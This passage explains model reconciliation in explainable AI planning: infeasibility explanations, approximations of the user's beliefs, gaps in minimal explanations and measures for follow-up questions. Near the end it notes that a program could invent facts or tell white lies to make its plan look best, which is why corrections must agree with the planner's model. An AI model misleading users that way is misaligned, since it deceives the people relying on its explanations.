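Suppose an operator expects a pump to fill an empty tank to 10 metres within three minutes. The planner's model has a path from "filling" to "full", so the sequence of steps looks fine, but the water rises by at most 2 metres a minute and can reach only 6 metres in that time. Sarwar's program checks the paths for missing or incorrect steps, then uses linear programming to test whether each path can satisfy the numerical constraints. If one can't, the program finds an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold, although removing any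 one would make the rest possible. Here the set would be the empty tank, the maximum rate of 2 metres a minute, and the target of 10 metres in three minutes.

The program then shows the user the cause, just as Chakraborti and colleagues' program supplies a missing condition. The operator can check each constraint and may find one is wrong, perhaps because someone has fitted a faster pump. Sarwar tested the technique on models of an automated warehouse and a water-level monitor.

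The thesis also presents a way to explain why a task is impossible. The program finds waypoints that the possible paths have in common, uses them to break the task into smaller ones, and works out which of those are impossible. This resembles task decomposition, but the program finds the smaller tasks itself instead of using hand-written methods.

### Guessing what the user believes

All these explanations depend on the program's model of what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner had the user's model in the same formal language as its own. They acknowledged that in practice the planner would have to learn the user's model, which might also be less detailed. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) describes the user's model in its notation as the agent's approximation. The guarantee that the plan will look optimal therefore applies to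 the approximation, and the actual user may still disagree.

Users with different beliefs can expect the same result. Suppose a second owner knows that flooring needs finished plaster and that sanding needs finished painting, but thinks plastering takes one day. This owner also expects the work to take four days, with plastering on day 1, flooring on day 2, carpentry on day 3 and varnishing on day 4. The explanation should tell them that plastering takes three days. They already know that flooring needs finished plaster, so repeating it wouldn't help.

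The program could tell the two owners apart by asking each to write out their four-day plan. One would have people laying floors while the plasterers were still at work, and the other would have the plasterers gone by day 2. This is the advantage of Sreedharan and colleagues' approach, which works from a suggested alternative and needs only a range of possible models, though the range must include the right one. Their 2018 method assumes that the user's model is incomplete but not wrong, so it would cover the first owner but not the second. The 2021 version also allows for mistaken beliefs.

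A user may also have all the facts and still not see why the plan is best. The 2017 definition assumes that the user can work out the optimal plan in any model as well as the planner can. That's reasonable for six decorating jobs, but not for a turbine overhaul with hundreds of activities. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address this gap in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* by simplifying the model, so that the user has less to work through.

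The planner's model, rather than the user's, may be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues' search only moves the user's model towards the planner's, although they suggest that the user could dispute a correction. This is a strength of the approach, because a correction states one of the model's assumptions openly, while a second plan only compares two results from the same model. An owner who is told "flooring needs finished plaster" can ask a floor layer whether that's true.

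### What a minimal explanation leaves out

The owner who hears only about the plaster now agrees that six days is the shortest possible time. But the owner still doesn't know that the floors can't be sanded until the painting is finished, and may decide to bring the painters in on day 6, after the carpentry. In the owner's model this causes no delay, because the painters and the floor sanders can work on the same day. In reality, the sanding has to wait until day 7.

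So the explanation meets the formal definition of completeness, but the owner could still make an expensive mistake. A monotonic explanation wouldn't help, because in this example it's the same sentence about plaster. Both definitions cover only the user's opinion of the explained plan, not their ability to change it.

The robot example has a more dangerous version of this problem. The user learns from the monotonic explanation that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso, but not that the arm has to be tucked. If all actions cost the same, the user will think the robot could just as well lower its torso and leave its arm out. The robot's plan is still optimal in the user's model because the two plans tie in cost. A user who then steers the robot without tucking its arm could tip it over.

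A follow-up question can bring out a missing fact. If the owner asks why painting can't come after carpentry, the program can compare the original six-day plan with the seven-day plan that results. Krarup and colleagues, in their study of how people explain such differences, define two measures of what happens when a program removes a detail from both versions of the problem. Convergence is how much of the difference disappears, and perturbation is how much the original plan's cost changes:

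convergence = 1 − (difference without the detail ÷ original difference)

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ original cost

| Detail removed | Original version | Painting after carpentry | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 7 days | – | – |
| Sanding needs finished painting | 6 days | 6 days | 1 | 0 |
| Flooring needs finished plaster | 4 days | 5 days | 0 | 1/3 |

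The fact about painting is the right answer to this question because it explains the whole difference and leaves the original plan's length unchanged. The fact about plaster fully explained the six days, but it is irrelevant to this question. However, the owner has to ask, and an owner who sees no problem with having the painters in on day 6 has no reason to ask.

There may also be several minimal explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that users value some of them more than others, even when the formal definition treats them as equivalent. A program therefore can't choose between them just by counting corrections. In a house, it would make sense to give extra weight to facts that someone needs to avoid ruining a floor, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that their search can handle corrections that are weighted differently.

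They also require every correction to agree with the planner's model. Without that rule, a program could invent whatever facts made its plan look best, and they raise the possibility of white lies. The requirement that the plan be optimal in the planner's own model matters for a similar reason. Suppose a planner picks the slow wiring method because it comes first on a list, and the owner has never heard of the fast one. The slow plan already looks optimal to the owner, so a program that checked only the owner's model would find nothing to explain.
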